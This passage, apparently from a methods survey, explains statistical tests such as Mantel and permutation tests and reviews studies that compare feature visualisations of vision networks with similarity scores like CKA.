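Steps 5 and 6 are a Mantel test. *Identification of genes associated with complex traits by testing the genetic dissimilarity* explains that the test began as a way to find clusters of disease in space and time. The original version uses ordinary correlation. *Statistical and computational methods for integrating microbiome, host genomics, and metabolomics data* reports that this version loses power when the relation isn't linear, and that rank correlation relaxes the assumption of linearity. Rank correlation is the better choice here because there is no reason to expect a linear relation between CKA and ratings on a seven-point scale.

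Ten layers give 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, which are no more independent than the 45 pairs of networks in *ReSi*. If one layer's pictures are unusually dark, the ratings for all nine of its pairs may be low. If that layer also has an unusual CKA with the others, nine points move together and can create a correlation by themselves. To be significant at the usual two-sided 5% level, a correlation would have to reach 0.29 with 45 independent points and 0.63 with ten. The right threshold for this study depends on how much of the variation belongs to whole layers, and shuffling the layer labels estimates that threshold from the data. Each shuffle must move a layer's whole row and column together, because shuffling the 45 ratings individually would treat them as independent.

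### A Mantel test by hand

With only four layers, it is possible to check every order of the labels. Here are made-up results:

| Pair of layers | Layers apart | CKA | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 6.0 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 4.8 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 0.70 | 5.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 3.1 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 0.40 | 3.6 |
| 1 and 4 | 3 | 0.20 | 1.9 |

The rank correlation between CKA and the ratings is 0.89. A permutation test recalculates this correlation for each of the 24 possible orders of the four labels in the visual matrix. Swapping labels 1 and 2, for instance, gives the pair 1 and 3 the rating that belonged to 2 and 3. None of the 23 orders other than the original produces a correlation as high as 0.89, so the exact p-value is 1/24, or 0.042.

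With four layers, a permutation test can't give a p-value below 1/24 (about 0.04), even for a perfect correlation, because the original order is always one of the 24 orders. Drawing 9,999 random shuffles wouldn't lower this limit, since about one in 24 would restore the original order and equal the observed correlation. The smallest possible p-value is 1/6 (0.17) with three layers, which is too large for significance at the 5% level, and 1/120 with five. Ten layers have more than 3.6 million orders, so the number of orders no longer limits the p-value in practice.

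### Distance between layers

Reversing the order of the layers gives a correlation of 0.83, the second highest in the example. Reversal matches almost every layer with the wrong partner but keeps adjacent layers adjacent. This suggests that much of the original correlation of 0.89 comes from the distance between layers.

Within one network, CKA usually falls as layers get further apart, since each layer computes its activations from the previous one. Pictures also change with depth, from edges and colours to parts of objects. Both matrices can therefore depend on the layers' positions even if the pictures provide no further information about CKA. In the example, how close two layers are has a rank correlation of 0.93 with their CKA, so layer numbers alone predict CKA better than the ratings do.

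The ordinary Mantel test correctly shows that the ratings carry information about CKA, but the researcher probably wants to know whether they carry any that the layer numbers don't. A partial Mantel test addresses this. *Craniometric Data Supports Demic Diffusion Model for the Spread of Agriculture* describes the procedure, which uses regression to predict each matrix from a third one and then runs the Mantel test on the residuals. *Global analysis of gene expression and projection target correlations* uses it for a very similar problem. Nearby places in the mouse brain tend to express similar genes and to project to similar targets, so distance in the brain could have explained why the gene expression and projection matrices agreed.

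In the four-layer example, the rank correlation of CKA with closeness and that of the ratings with closeness are both 0.926. The correlation that remains after removing closeness is

(0.886 − 0.926²) / (1 − 0.926²) = 0.20.

Half of the 24 orders give a remaining correlation at least this high, so p = 0.5 and the result is no longer significant at the 5% level.

*Unpacking lithic assemblage variability in the Early Upper Palaeolithic* warns that partial Mantel tests may not fully remove the effect of spatial position. For a relation between stone tools and distance, it reports a p-value below 0.001 with a partial Mantel test, but 0.005 and 0.017 with two settings of a method that corrects for this problem. *Dynamics of Cultural Transmission in Native Americans of the High Great Plains* reports criticism of the test's power and error rates in comparisons of cultures, especially when the matrices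 that researchers want to separate are highly correlated. CKA and layer distance are often highly correlated within a single network.

A safer test would compare the layer at one fixed depth in each of ten networks of the same design, so that depth can't explain why some pairs are more alike than others. If the networks come from several families, family can become the confounder instead. A researcher can then shuffle labels only within each family, as You and colleagues did with model sizes, though this leaves fewer possible orders.

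### Generalising to new raters and new layers

The Mantel test treats the ratings as fixed, so it doesn't measure how much the result would change with other raters or other layers. One alternative is to compute the correlation for each rater and use a t-test to check whether the average is above zero. This accounts for differences between raters, but not for the choice of layers.

Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, studied the equivalent problem in neuroscience, where researchers measure several subjects' brain responses to a set of stimuli and test which model best predicts the dissimilarities between those responses. In one simulation, two models predicted the brain data equally well across 1,000 stimuli, but each simulated experiment used only a small sample of them. Tests that treated only the subjects as a random sample often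 favoured one model. Their false-positive rate was meant to be 5%, but it rose with the number of subjects and reached 60% with 40. This happened because adding subjects makes the estimate for the sampled stimuli more precise without making those stimuli more representative.

In a study of pictures, raters play the role of subjects and layers play the role of stimuli. Forty raters can establish very precisely how well the visual similarity of the pictures follows CKA in ten particular layers, but the result may not hold for other layers.

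Schütt and colleagues use a corrected bootstrap to estimate how much a result would vary across subjects and stimuli. A bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the data, with replacement. Without the correction, resampling both subjects and stimuli counts the measurement noise three times. Suppose the true variance is 7, with 1 from subjects, 4 from stimuli and 2 from noise. Resampling only subjects gives 1 + 2 = 3, and resampling only stimuli gives 4 + 2 = 6, because both estimates include the noise. Resampling both gives 1 + 4 + 3 × 2 = 11. The correction doubles the sum of the first two estimates and subtracts the third, giving 2 × (3 + 6) − 11 = 7, the true total.

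In simulations, the corrected estimate was accurate with at least 20 subjects and 40 stimuli. With fewer than about 40 stimuli, resampling the stimuli overestimated the variance, which made the tests too conservative. Ten layers are well below that number. It would be easier to reach 40 by studying single units, but 40 units form 780 pairs, so each rater would have to see only some of them.

A positive correlation is also weak evidence. Schütt and colleagues point out that tables of dissimilarities tend to correlate positively even for very different representations, because physically similar stimuli are similar in almost any representation. They warn against treating a significant correlation as support for one particular model, and recommend comparing that model with rivals. For pictures, useful rivals would be the distance between layers and the similarity of the pictures' average colours.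 If similarity in average colour follows CKA as well as the raters' judgements do, the ratings may reflect only colour.

### Rater reliability as a ceiling

Noise in the visual similarity ratings and the CKA scores limits how strongly the two can correlate. A common approximation for the highest observable correlation is √(R₁R₂), where R₁ is the reliability of the average ratings and R₂ is the reliability of the scores. Reliability is the expected correlation between two repetitions of the same measurement. If individual raters' ratings correlate with one another at r, the average of m raters' ratings has a reliability of mr / (1 + (m − 1)r).

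The crowd workers who judged covered photographs in 2021 agreed only a little better than chance. If raters of picture pairs correlated at 0.2 and CKA had no noise, the ceilings would be:

| Raters per pair | Reliability of the average | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 40 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

A correlation of 0.4 would therefore be close to the maximum for a study with one rater per pair, but less than half the maximum for one with 40 raters per pair. Schütt and colleagues consider comparing a model with this maximum, or "noise ceiling", central to judging it, and give little weight to comparing it with chance.

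The choice of units adds noise, as do the raters. If a sheet shows only a few of a layer's 512 units, another random selection could look quite different. Forty people rating the same sheets would agree with each other, but the ceiling would be too high for the layers themselves. A researcher can check this by making two independent sheets for each layer and correlating their ratings.

### Several tests at once

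Comparing three kinds of picture with seven similarity scores takes 21 tests. If the tests were independent and no real relation existed, at least one p-value would be below 0.05 about 66% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.0024 here. A permutation test on four layers couldn't reach significance even if only two tests were run, because its smallest possible p-value is 1/24 (about 0.042) and the corrected threshold would be 0.025.

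The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when the tests overlap, as they do for RSA and CKA. A better option is to use the same shuffled labels for all 21 tests, record the highest of the 21 correlations for each shuffle, and compare the observed correlations with those maxima. Gröger and colleagues use the same method to test the best of many layer pairs. For their 204 pairs of models, they instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. You and colleagues also use this procedure. It suits a survey of many models better than a study with one main claim.

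### Power and results that are not significant

Power is the probability that a study detects a relation of a given size. If the 45 pairs from ten layers were independent, a one-sided test at the 5% level would need an observed correlation of about 0.25 to reach significance, and it would miss a true correlation of that size about half the time. Because the pairs aren't independent, the actual power would usually be lower. Mantel tests may also be less sensitive than the alternatives. *Future Tense and Economic Decisions* reviews a dispute about their reliability and cites a finding that they miss real relations more often than standard regression does.

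In Schütt and colleagues' simulations, sensitivity rose with the number of subjects, stimuli and repetitions, and adding more of whichever caused the most variation helped most. For pictures, that would often be layers. In the example above, the ceiling is 0.85 with ten raters per pair, and another 30 raters would raise it only to 0.95. Using twenty layers instead of ten would increase the number of pairs from 45 to 190.

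Requiring a test to generalise to new stimuli also makes it more conservative. A reviewer of the paper asked whether this would lead to missed effects. Schütt and colleagues replied that the less conservative methods are invalid once the stimuli vary, but accepted that other methods might have more power.

A non-significant result therefore doesn't show that pictures are uninformative. The study may have had too few layers or unreliable raters. All its pairs of layers may have had a CKA between 0.90 and 0.95, which is too little variation to test whether visual similarity changes with CKA. Or the pictures may reflect a different property, such as one-to-one matches between units, which CKA doesn't measure.

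A confidence interval shows which correlations the data can rule out. If the study found a correlation of 0.15, the 95% interval would run from about −0.15 to 0.42 even with 45 independent pairs, and would usually be wider in practice. That result is compatible with both no relation and a moderately useful one. To argue that pictures are uninformative, the researcher should state the smallest correlation that would matter, such as 0.3, before collecting data, and then show that the whole interval lies below it.

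## Studies that compare pictures with measured similarity

A direct test of whether visual similarity follows measured similarity would need ratings of how alike many pairs of pictures look, a similarity score for each pair, and a comparison with shuffled labels. None of the studies below combines all three. Most show pictures next to a score, and in several, both come from the same activations, which guarantees some agreement. The studies are more informative about how visual and measured similarity can differ.

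### Do visualisations activate a network as photographs do?

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether InceptionV1 processes a visualisation of a class in the same way as photographs of that class. They used the units in the last layer because each stands for one ImageNet class, so what it should respond to is known. If the visualisation for the "cat" unit shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate the earlier layers roughly as photographs of cats do.

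For each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations for two images, and averaged it over three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class (s_same), two photographs of different classes (s_diff), and a photograph and a visualisation of the same class (s_vis). They then rescaled the last of these:

(s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff).

A value of 1 means that a visualisation is as similar to photographs of its class as those photographs are to each other, and 0 means that it is no more similar to them than photographs of other classes are. In a made-up example with correlations of 0.30 for the same class, 0.20 for different classes and 0.21 for visualisations, the value is (0.21 − 0.20) / (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.1.

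Comparing every pair of photographs in all 138 layers and sub-layers would have taken about 1,800 years, so the researchers computed the rank correlation for only a fraction of the pairs. They picked ten classes at random, made ten visualisations for each, and left out photographs that the network misclassified.

The rescaled similarity stays close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rises in the last third. So in many early and middle layers, photographs of cats are no closer to visualisations of cats than to photographs of pizza. Some of the late rise is expected, because the optimiser worked directly on a unit in the last layer. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a high correlation in late layers doesn't show that the activations arose in the same way.

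The check in this study tests an assumption behind many uses of visualisations, that the network processes the picture like the inputs it is supposed to explain. The study addresses neither of the two null hypotheses, because it compares different images within one network, whereas both hypotheses concern two representations of the same images. It also has no p-value. The shaded band around the curve shows how much the values vary between neighbouring layers, and the paper states that the band doesn't indicate statistical significance.

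One objection to the result is that the correlation compares activations position by position. The largest layer has 802,816 values (64 channels at 112 × 112 positions), so an image with a cat on the left and one with a cat on the right can have a low correlation even if they activate the same channels. The rescaling corrects for part of this, since the cat's position also varies between photographs. But photographs tend to share a layout, with one object near the middle, while visualisations often repeat parts of the object all over the image. Averaging each channel over its positions before computing the correlation would show how much of the gap comes from layout.

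A small denominator also makes the rescaled value sensitive to errors. If two photographs of cats are hardly more alike in an early layer than a cat and a pizza, s_same − s_diff is tiny. With a difference of 0.02, an error of 0.01 in s_vis changes the rescaled value by 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues dropped the few layers with a difference below 0.01 and smoothed the curve over seven neighbouring layers. This helps, but the exact height of the curve in the early layers still means little.

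Early layers arguably needn't match, because a picture with strange colours and textures may still show the right parts. Geirhos and colleagues accept this for low-level features, but reply that a useful picture should at least match in the middle and later layers, which earlier work had described as responding to parts of objects and complex concepts. I find this reply convincing for the middle layers, so I give less weight to the flat stretch at the very start of the curve than to the flat stretch after it.

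A reviewer suggested that visualisations might fail because they are unlike the training images. Geirhos and colleagues computed new baselines from ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs of the same classes, and from NINCO, whose photographs show objects from none of those classes. Except in the last few layers, two same-class photographs from either set were still much more alike than a visualisation and an ImageNet photograph. This rules out a modest shift in the kind of image as the explanation, but not a large one, since both sets consist of photographs, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. But if visualisations are so unlike photographs that the network processes them differently, that is itself a reason to distrust them.

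The study's most serious limitation is that it covers only one network, one layer's units, ten classes and the 2017 visualisation method. Researchers mostly use visualisations for units in hidden layers, where the check is harder to run because nobody knows in advance which photographs belong with which unit. VITAL would probably do better, since it matches photographs' activations in earlier layers.

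Passing the check wouldn't prove that a picture is right, either. Suppose all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, but it could mislead people into thinking the unit detects cows.

### Changing the pictures but not the representation

The same paper contains a more clear-cut comparison, though its authors present it as a way to fool visualisations. Geirhos and colleagues altered one layer of ResNet-50 by adding a second term to each of its 512 units:

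new activation = y + ReLU(z − c),

where y is the original activation, z is the output of an added filter, and c is a constant large enough that no photograph in the training set makes the second term positive. Suppose the highest value of z for any photograph is 10, and c is also 10. The added term is then 0 for every photograph. Optimised images usually produce far higher activations than photographs do, so an optimiser might raise z to 50, and the added term would contribute 40. The optimiser therefore produces a picture of whatever the added filter responds to.

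After the change, all 512 units had nearly identical visualisations. The network's accuracy did not change, and neither did its predictions on any of the 10,000 photographs from ImageNet-V2 or the 5,878 from NINCO.

The altered layer has exactly the same activation matrix as the original on the training photographs, so CKA, neighbour overlap and one-to-one matching would all give their highest possible value. Yet the two layers' visualisations look nothing alike. Within the altered layer, 512 units have the same visualisation but respond to different photographs.

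One example is enough to show that visualisations need not follow measured similarity, so no statistical test is necessary. The example does not show how often this happens without deliberate interference. The result also depends on which images are used to compute the score. The mismatch arises because the score and the pictures cover different inputs. The layers are the same on photographs but differ on optimised images, which activate the added filters. A CKA computed on a mixture of both could therefore detect the change.

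### Comparing networks concept by concept

Kondapaneni and colleagues designed a method, RSVC, that produces a similarity score and a set of pictures from the same comparison. It works on one class at a time, for example blue jays:

1. For each network, collect images that it classifies as blue jays. Cut every image into 16 patches and enlarge each patch to the network's usual input size.
2. Record a layer's activations for the patches in a matrix A, with one row per patch.
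3. Factorise the matrix as A ≈ UW. Each of the ten rows of W is a concept, which is a pattern of activation across the layer's units. Each row of U contains ten coefficients, which give the amount of each concept in one patch.
4. Pool the patches from both networks and recompute U for all of them, keeping each network's concepts fixed.
5. Predict the first network's coefficients, U₁, from the second network's activations, A₂, by choosing the weights M that minimise the mean squared error of A₂M plus λ‖M‖₁.
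6. For each concept, compute the correlation between the predicted and the real coefficients on images that played no part in the fitting. This correlation is the concept similarity.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 in the other direction.

Suppose a layer has three units, the concept "tail" is the pattern (2, 1, 0), and the concept "sky" is (0, 0, 3). A patch with activations (4, 2, 3) is then twice the tail pattern plus the sky pattern, so its row of U is (2, 1). The term ‖M‖₁ in step 5 is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. It pushes most weights to zero, so each prediction relies on only a few units.

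A simpler method matches each concept in one network with the most highly correlated concept in the other. But if one network has a single concept for dogs' ears and snouts and the other has one for each, neither separate concept would match well, although the networks contain the same information. The regression avoids this problem by using a weighted sum of concepts. Kondapaneni and colleagues use the simpler method only to compare many layers quickly, and find that it usually gives lower values than the regression. By the simpler measure, the networks' concepts were most alike in early layers and grew less alike with depth, apart from a slight rise near the end.

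The scores also depend on the settings. A larger λ lowers them, and extracting more than ten concepts adds a disproportionate number of dissimilar ones, so a concept similarity of 0.6 is hard to interpret on its own. The most useful reference point is how well a network's activations predict its own concepts. These scores were clearly higher than those between networks.

#### A planted difference

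To check the method, the team trained two ResNet-18 networks on photographs of birds, some with a small pink square added. For the first network, the square appeared on 70% of the photographs of one species, the common eider, so it helped identify that species. For the second, it appeared on half of the photographs of every species, so it did not help. The first network had a concept that clearly responded to pink squares. The second network's activations could not predict that concept, with a similarity of about 0, but they predicted two of the first network's other eider concepts, the bird's black and white pattern and a background of water, very well.

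The pictures matched the scores in this case. The patches with the highest coefficients contained the square, and the patches that the second network most over-predicted were mostly background. This is good evidence that the method can find a difference that is large, simple and easy to see, but differences between ordinary networks are rarely like that.

#### The replacement test

A low similarity might reflect errors on patches that have no effect on the network's output. The replacement test checks for this by replacing one concept's column in the first network's matrix U₁ with the values predicted from the second network. It then multiplies the modified matrix by W₁ to get activations and passes them through the rest of the first network. In the example above, if the second network predicts 0.5 for the tail instead of 2, the patch's activations change from (4, 2, 3) to (1, 0.5, 3). If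 the concept matters to the decision, the network may no longer classify the patch as a blue jay.

For comparison, the researchers ran the same test with the values predicted from the first network's own activations. They then measured how much the two versions differed in activations, output probabilities and chosen class. Across four pairs of networks, larger drops in similarity went with larger differences in activations. They also went with larger changes in the outputs, but only for concepts that were important to the decision by a separate measure. For unimportant concepts, the outputs hardly changed.

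Kondapaneni and colleagues describe these trends from scatter plots and report no correlation or p-value. The first trend also follows partly from arithmetic, since a column with larger errors will usually change the activations more. The effect on the outputs is more informative because it was not guaranteed.

#### Who judged the pictures?

RSVC could be used to test whether visual similarity follows measured similarity. Every concept has a score and two sets of patches, so viewers could rate how alike the two sets look. The paper doesn't report such a test. The researchers interpret the pictures themselves and use GPT-4o, a language model, as a second interpreter.

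In one example, a ResNet-50 concept for the class "barbell" responds to hands lifting barbells. Predictions of this concept from a small vision transformer's activations are too high for patches with weight plates and too low for patches with hands and people. The researchers conclude that the transformer has no separate feature for hands lifting weights. GPT-4o also described the concept's top patches as people exercising and the most over-predicted patches as equipment.

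GPT-4o classified the two sets of pictures as different in meaning for all six low-similarity concepts it was given, but it was given no high-similarity concepts for comparison. If it would call 90% of all such pairs different, it would do so for six out of six about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). It was also prompted to describe the differences before giving its verdict. As noted earlier, the over-predicted patches can look different even if two concepts are nearly identical.

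The study therefore leaves the second null hypothesis untested. The concept similarities do bear on the first, that the two representations are unrelated. Most were above 0.6 on new images, which would be very unlikely for unrelated networks, although the researchers did not shuffle the images to find the chance level. A small extension would test the second hypothesis. GPT-4o or human viewers could judge a random sample of concepts across the whole range of scores, without knowing the scores, and the researchers could then shuffle the scores among the concepts. The shuffle would have to account for the fact that concepts from the same class and the same pair of networks share patches.

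### Pictures of the disagreements

The same three researchers later developed a method that looks directly for differences between representations. The earlier section on top-activating images described the case that motivated it, in which two versions of a digit classifier had effectively the same displays but different representations. Kondapaneni and colleagues also extracted concepts from both versions with sparse autoencoders, another standard method. The less accurate version's pictures looked better separated than the more accurate version's, so a viewer could easily have mistaken it for the better network.

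Their method, Representational Difference Explanations (RDX), looks for groups of images that are close together in representation A but not in representation B:

1. For each image, rank all the others by distance, separately in A and in B. Call the ranks of image j, as seen from image i, a and b.
2. Compute G = tanh(γ(a − b) / min(a, b)), where γ is a constant. G is negative if the two images are closer in A, and tanh keeps it between −1 and 1.
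3. Turn G into an affinity, exp(−βG), where β is another constant. The affinity is large for pairs that are close in A only.
4. Group the images so that affinities within each group are high, and discard the group with the lowest average affinity.
5. From each remaining group, display the image whose affinities with its nearest neighbours are highest, along with those neighbours.

Dividing by the smaller rank gives more weight to differences that involve near neighbours. If one pair has ranks of 500 and 600 and another has ranks of 1 and 101, the difference is −100 for both, but dividing gives −0.2 for the first pair and −100 for the second. A change from nearest neighbour to 101st probably matters more than a change from 500th to 600th.

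The researchers evaluate the pictures with a "binary success rate", the share of image pairs in a display that are closer in A than in B. Random displays would score about 50%. RDX scored higher than every method they compared it with, including k-means clustering and sparse autoencoders. But RDX selects pairs that are closer in A, so a high rate mainly shows that the selection worked. It doesn't show that a viewer would notice anything, and the researchers warn that two methods can have the same success rate while their pictures focus on quite different things.

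The tests with known differences are better evidence. In one test, both networks learned from normal and upside-down digits, but only one had separate labels for the upside-down ones. The RDX pictures for the other network mixed normal and upside-down 6s, 7s and 9s, as expected, while the pictures from two standard methods showed no clear pattern. In another test, the researchers described bird photographs by 112 concept scores and then deleted the score for spotted wings. The RDX pictures showed birds with and without spots mixed together after the deletion. The standard method's pictures looked the same before and after, and had nothing to do with spots.

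With real models, it is harder to say whether the pictures show anything important. The researchers compared CLIP with a version fine-tuned on photographs of plants and animals, using four species of maple. The table gives the species counts for each display of nine photographs.

| Photographs close together only in | Largest number from one species, by display | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuned version | 9, 9, 7, 9, 9 | 43 of 45 |
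| The original CLIP | 3, 3, 4, 7, 8 | 25 of 45 |

The fine-tuned version groups the trees by species much more than the original does, which fits its higher accuracy in telling the species apart (79.6% against 75.2%). On photographs of crows and ravens, the two versions were almost equally accurate (78.7% and 79.0%), yet RDX still found displays that look meaningful, such as one of footprints and one of flocks. A clear picture of a difference is therefore weak evidence that the difference affects what the network can do.

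Like similarity scores, the pictures also depend on which changes to a representation the researcher chooses to ignore. Before comparing two representations, RDX can apply the linear map that brings their CKA as close to 1 as possible. Without this optional step, one display for the maples showed a group of trees in autumn colours, but the group disappeared when the step was added. Both networks could represent autumn colours, but the colours were more prominent in one representation than in the other.

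No one rated the pictures in any of the three experiments, and the second null hypothesis would be hard to test with RDX even if they had. RDX makes its pictures from the distances, so a correlation between the two would be partly circular. The planted differences avoid this problem because the researchers knew about them before making the pictures.

### Do different networks learn the same features?

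Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that analogous features form in different networks. This proposal, called universality, is the best-known claim about similarity between networks that rests largely on pictures. Their visualisations of curve detectors from several image classifiers look strikingly alike. Unit-matching studies support the claim less strongly. Li and colleagues, for instance, found close matches for some first-layer units but not for others.

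Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, looked for groups of units in two networks whose activations span the same space, so that weighted sums of each group can reproduce the other. This criterion doesn't require single units to match. Networks of the same design that differed only in their starting weights were less similar by this criterion than people had generally expected.

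Both sets of findings could be right, partly because they concern different proportions of the units. The claim about curve detectors requires only a handful of them in each network. If a layer has 512 units and 20 detect curves, those 20 could have counterparts in every network even if the other 492 had none. Olah and colleagues looked for particular features, whereas the matching studies averaged over whole layers or counted matches among all units.

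Two units can also belong to the same family without matching closely. Suppose two networks contain curve detectors, which are tested on drawn curves at 12 angles, spaced 30 degrees apart. Each detector has an activation of 2 at its preferred angle, 1 at the angles on either side, and 0 elsewhere. Network A has detectors for 0, 60, 120 degrees and so on, and network B has them for 30, 90, 150 degrees and so on. The visualisation of every detector shows a curve, so a viewer would probably say that the networks have learned the same feature.

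| Detector in network B, 30 degrees, compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Detector in network A, 0 degrees | 0.57 |
| Detector in network A, 60 degrees | 0.57 |
| Average of these two detectors | 0.84 |
| Detector in network A, 180 degrees | −0.29 |

The best one-to-one match is only 0.57, although both networks cover all the angles in the same way. The average of two neighbouring detectors is a closer match, which is why regression tends to find more similarity than matching does. Even this match isn't perfect, so a criterion that requires two groups of units to span exactly the same space could fail to match them.

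The results from RSVC fit this explanation. When Kondapaneni and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on bird images, using different random seeds, weighted sums of one network's units predicted most of the other's concepts very well. Leaving 169 classes of waterbird out of one network's training data lowered its accuracy from 34% to 25% but added only a few dissimilar concepts. Including photographs of cars in its training data added many more. For larger models fine-tuned on the same birds, concept similarity averaged 0.89 between two runs that started from the same pretrained model and 0.80 between runs that started from models with different pretraining.

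These figures suggest that networks with similar training share much of what weighted sums of their units can express, even where individual units have no close match. They don't confirm universality in the stronger sense of identical features, or show that people can recognise shared features from pictures. Researchers could test the latter by asking viewers to match visualisations from two networks and comparing their choices with the units' correlations. The test would have to include several detectors from the same family, or viewers could succeed by noticing broad differences, such as curves versus dog faces.

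### Odd-one-out choices and CKA

Another study is set up like a test of the second null hypothesis, with many pairs of networks and two similarities for each pair, but it has no viewers. It uses an odd-one-out task. Given photographs of a cat, a dog and a candelabra, most people would pick the candelabra. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) gave networks this task. For each set of three images, it computed the cosine similarity between every two rows of activations and took the image outside the most similar pair as the network's choice.

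One study measured how often each pair of more than 70 vision models made the same choice, and plotted this agreement against the pair's linear CKA. It describes the correlation as high but gives no coefficient or p-value. A Mantel test, which shuffles the model labels, would give a suitable p-value.

The networks' choices come from the same activations as CKA, and both depend on which images lie in similar directions. If two layers had a CKA of exactly 1 and their rows were centred, they would make the same choice every time. The result is a useful check that CKA reflects something simple about individual images, but it isn't independent evidence about how anything looks. Even a tiny p-value would not show that layers with higher CKA have more similar pictures.

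The human data in the same study are more relevant to pictures. They consist of 1.46 million choices by 5,301 crowd workers about photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Because people disagree, no model could match more than about 67% of these choices, and guessing would match 33%. The table shows how often two vision transformers matched people's choices before and after the researchers fitted a linear map to human choices about other objects.

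| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16, trained on ImageNet | 37.0% | 51.4% |
| ViT-G/14, trained on about three billion images | 53.9% | 61.2% |

Before the linear map was applied, ViT-L/16 was barely better than guessing at matching people's judgements, although it classifies 75% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Across all the models, classification accuracy was almost uncorrelated with agreement with people (0.10). So two photographs that are close together in an accurate network's representation may not look especially alike to a person, and a viewer seeing nothing in common among a set of nearest neighbours doesn't show that the network represents the photographs poorly.

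The improvement after the linear map suggests that the information people use is often present in the network but has too little weight. CKA is sensitive to such weights, while canonical correlation ignores them. Muttenthaler and colleagues did not test which similarity score comes closest to human judgements, but this kind of data would make such a test possible.

### Images that a layer treats as the same

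A feature visualisation depends on a single unit. Researchers can also optimise an image so that a whole layer responds to it as it does to a chosen photograph. They start with noise as the image x and adjust it to minimise ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖², where h gives the layer's activations and x₀ is the photograph. The result is called an inverted image, and also a model metamer if the activations match closely enough, after the term for physically different colours that look the same to people.

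Metamers show what a layer ignores, which photographs alone may not reveal. In the earlier example, the red car and the blue lorry are metamers of each other for layer P, but layer Q easily distinguishes them. A researcher can therefore compare two networks by making metamers for one and checking whether they are also metamers for the other.

Nanda and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a score in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. They make inverted images for one network, then use a similarity score such as CKA to compare the other network's activations for those images with its activations for the originals. Unlike ordinary CKA on photographs, this score can change when the networks swap roles, because one network may have all of the other's invariances and additional ones.

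In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather and colleagues (2023) made metamers for a range of vision and hearing models and asked people to identify them. Metamers from the late stages of a model were often completely unrecognisable to them. How well people recognised a model's metamers was closely related to how well other models did, so much of what each model ignores seems to be peculiar to that model.

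Of these studies, this one comes closest to comparing human judgements of pictures with measured similarity. How recognisable the pictures were did not track the models' scores on standard benchmarks of similarity to brain recordings, so a model could score as brain-like while treating a photograph and meaningless noise as the same. But the viewers named one image at a time and did not rate how alike two sets of pictures looked. The study also compared models with brains, whereas the second null hypothesis concerns pairs of layers or units.

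As with feature visualisations, a strong preference for natural-looking images can make an inverted image recognisable even if the layer has discarded most of the detail. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) trains a separate decoder network to turn a vision model's features back into images. Its reconstructions were better for models whose training included image-based tasks than for models trained only to match images with text. But a decoder can fill in plausible details from its own training, so a sharp reconstruction doesn't prove that the details were in the features.

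The same paper found that suitable rotations of the features changed the colours of the reconstructed images predictably. The CKA between the original and rotated features is exactly 1, yet the same decoder produces visibly different pictures from them.
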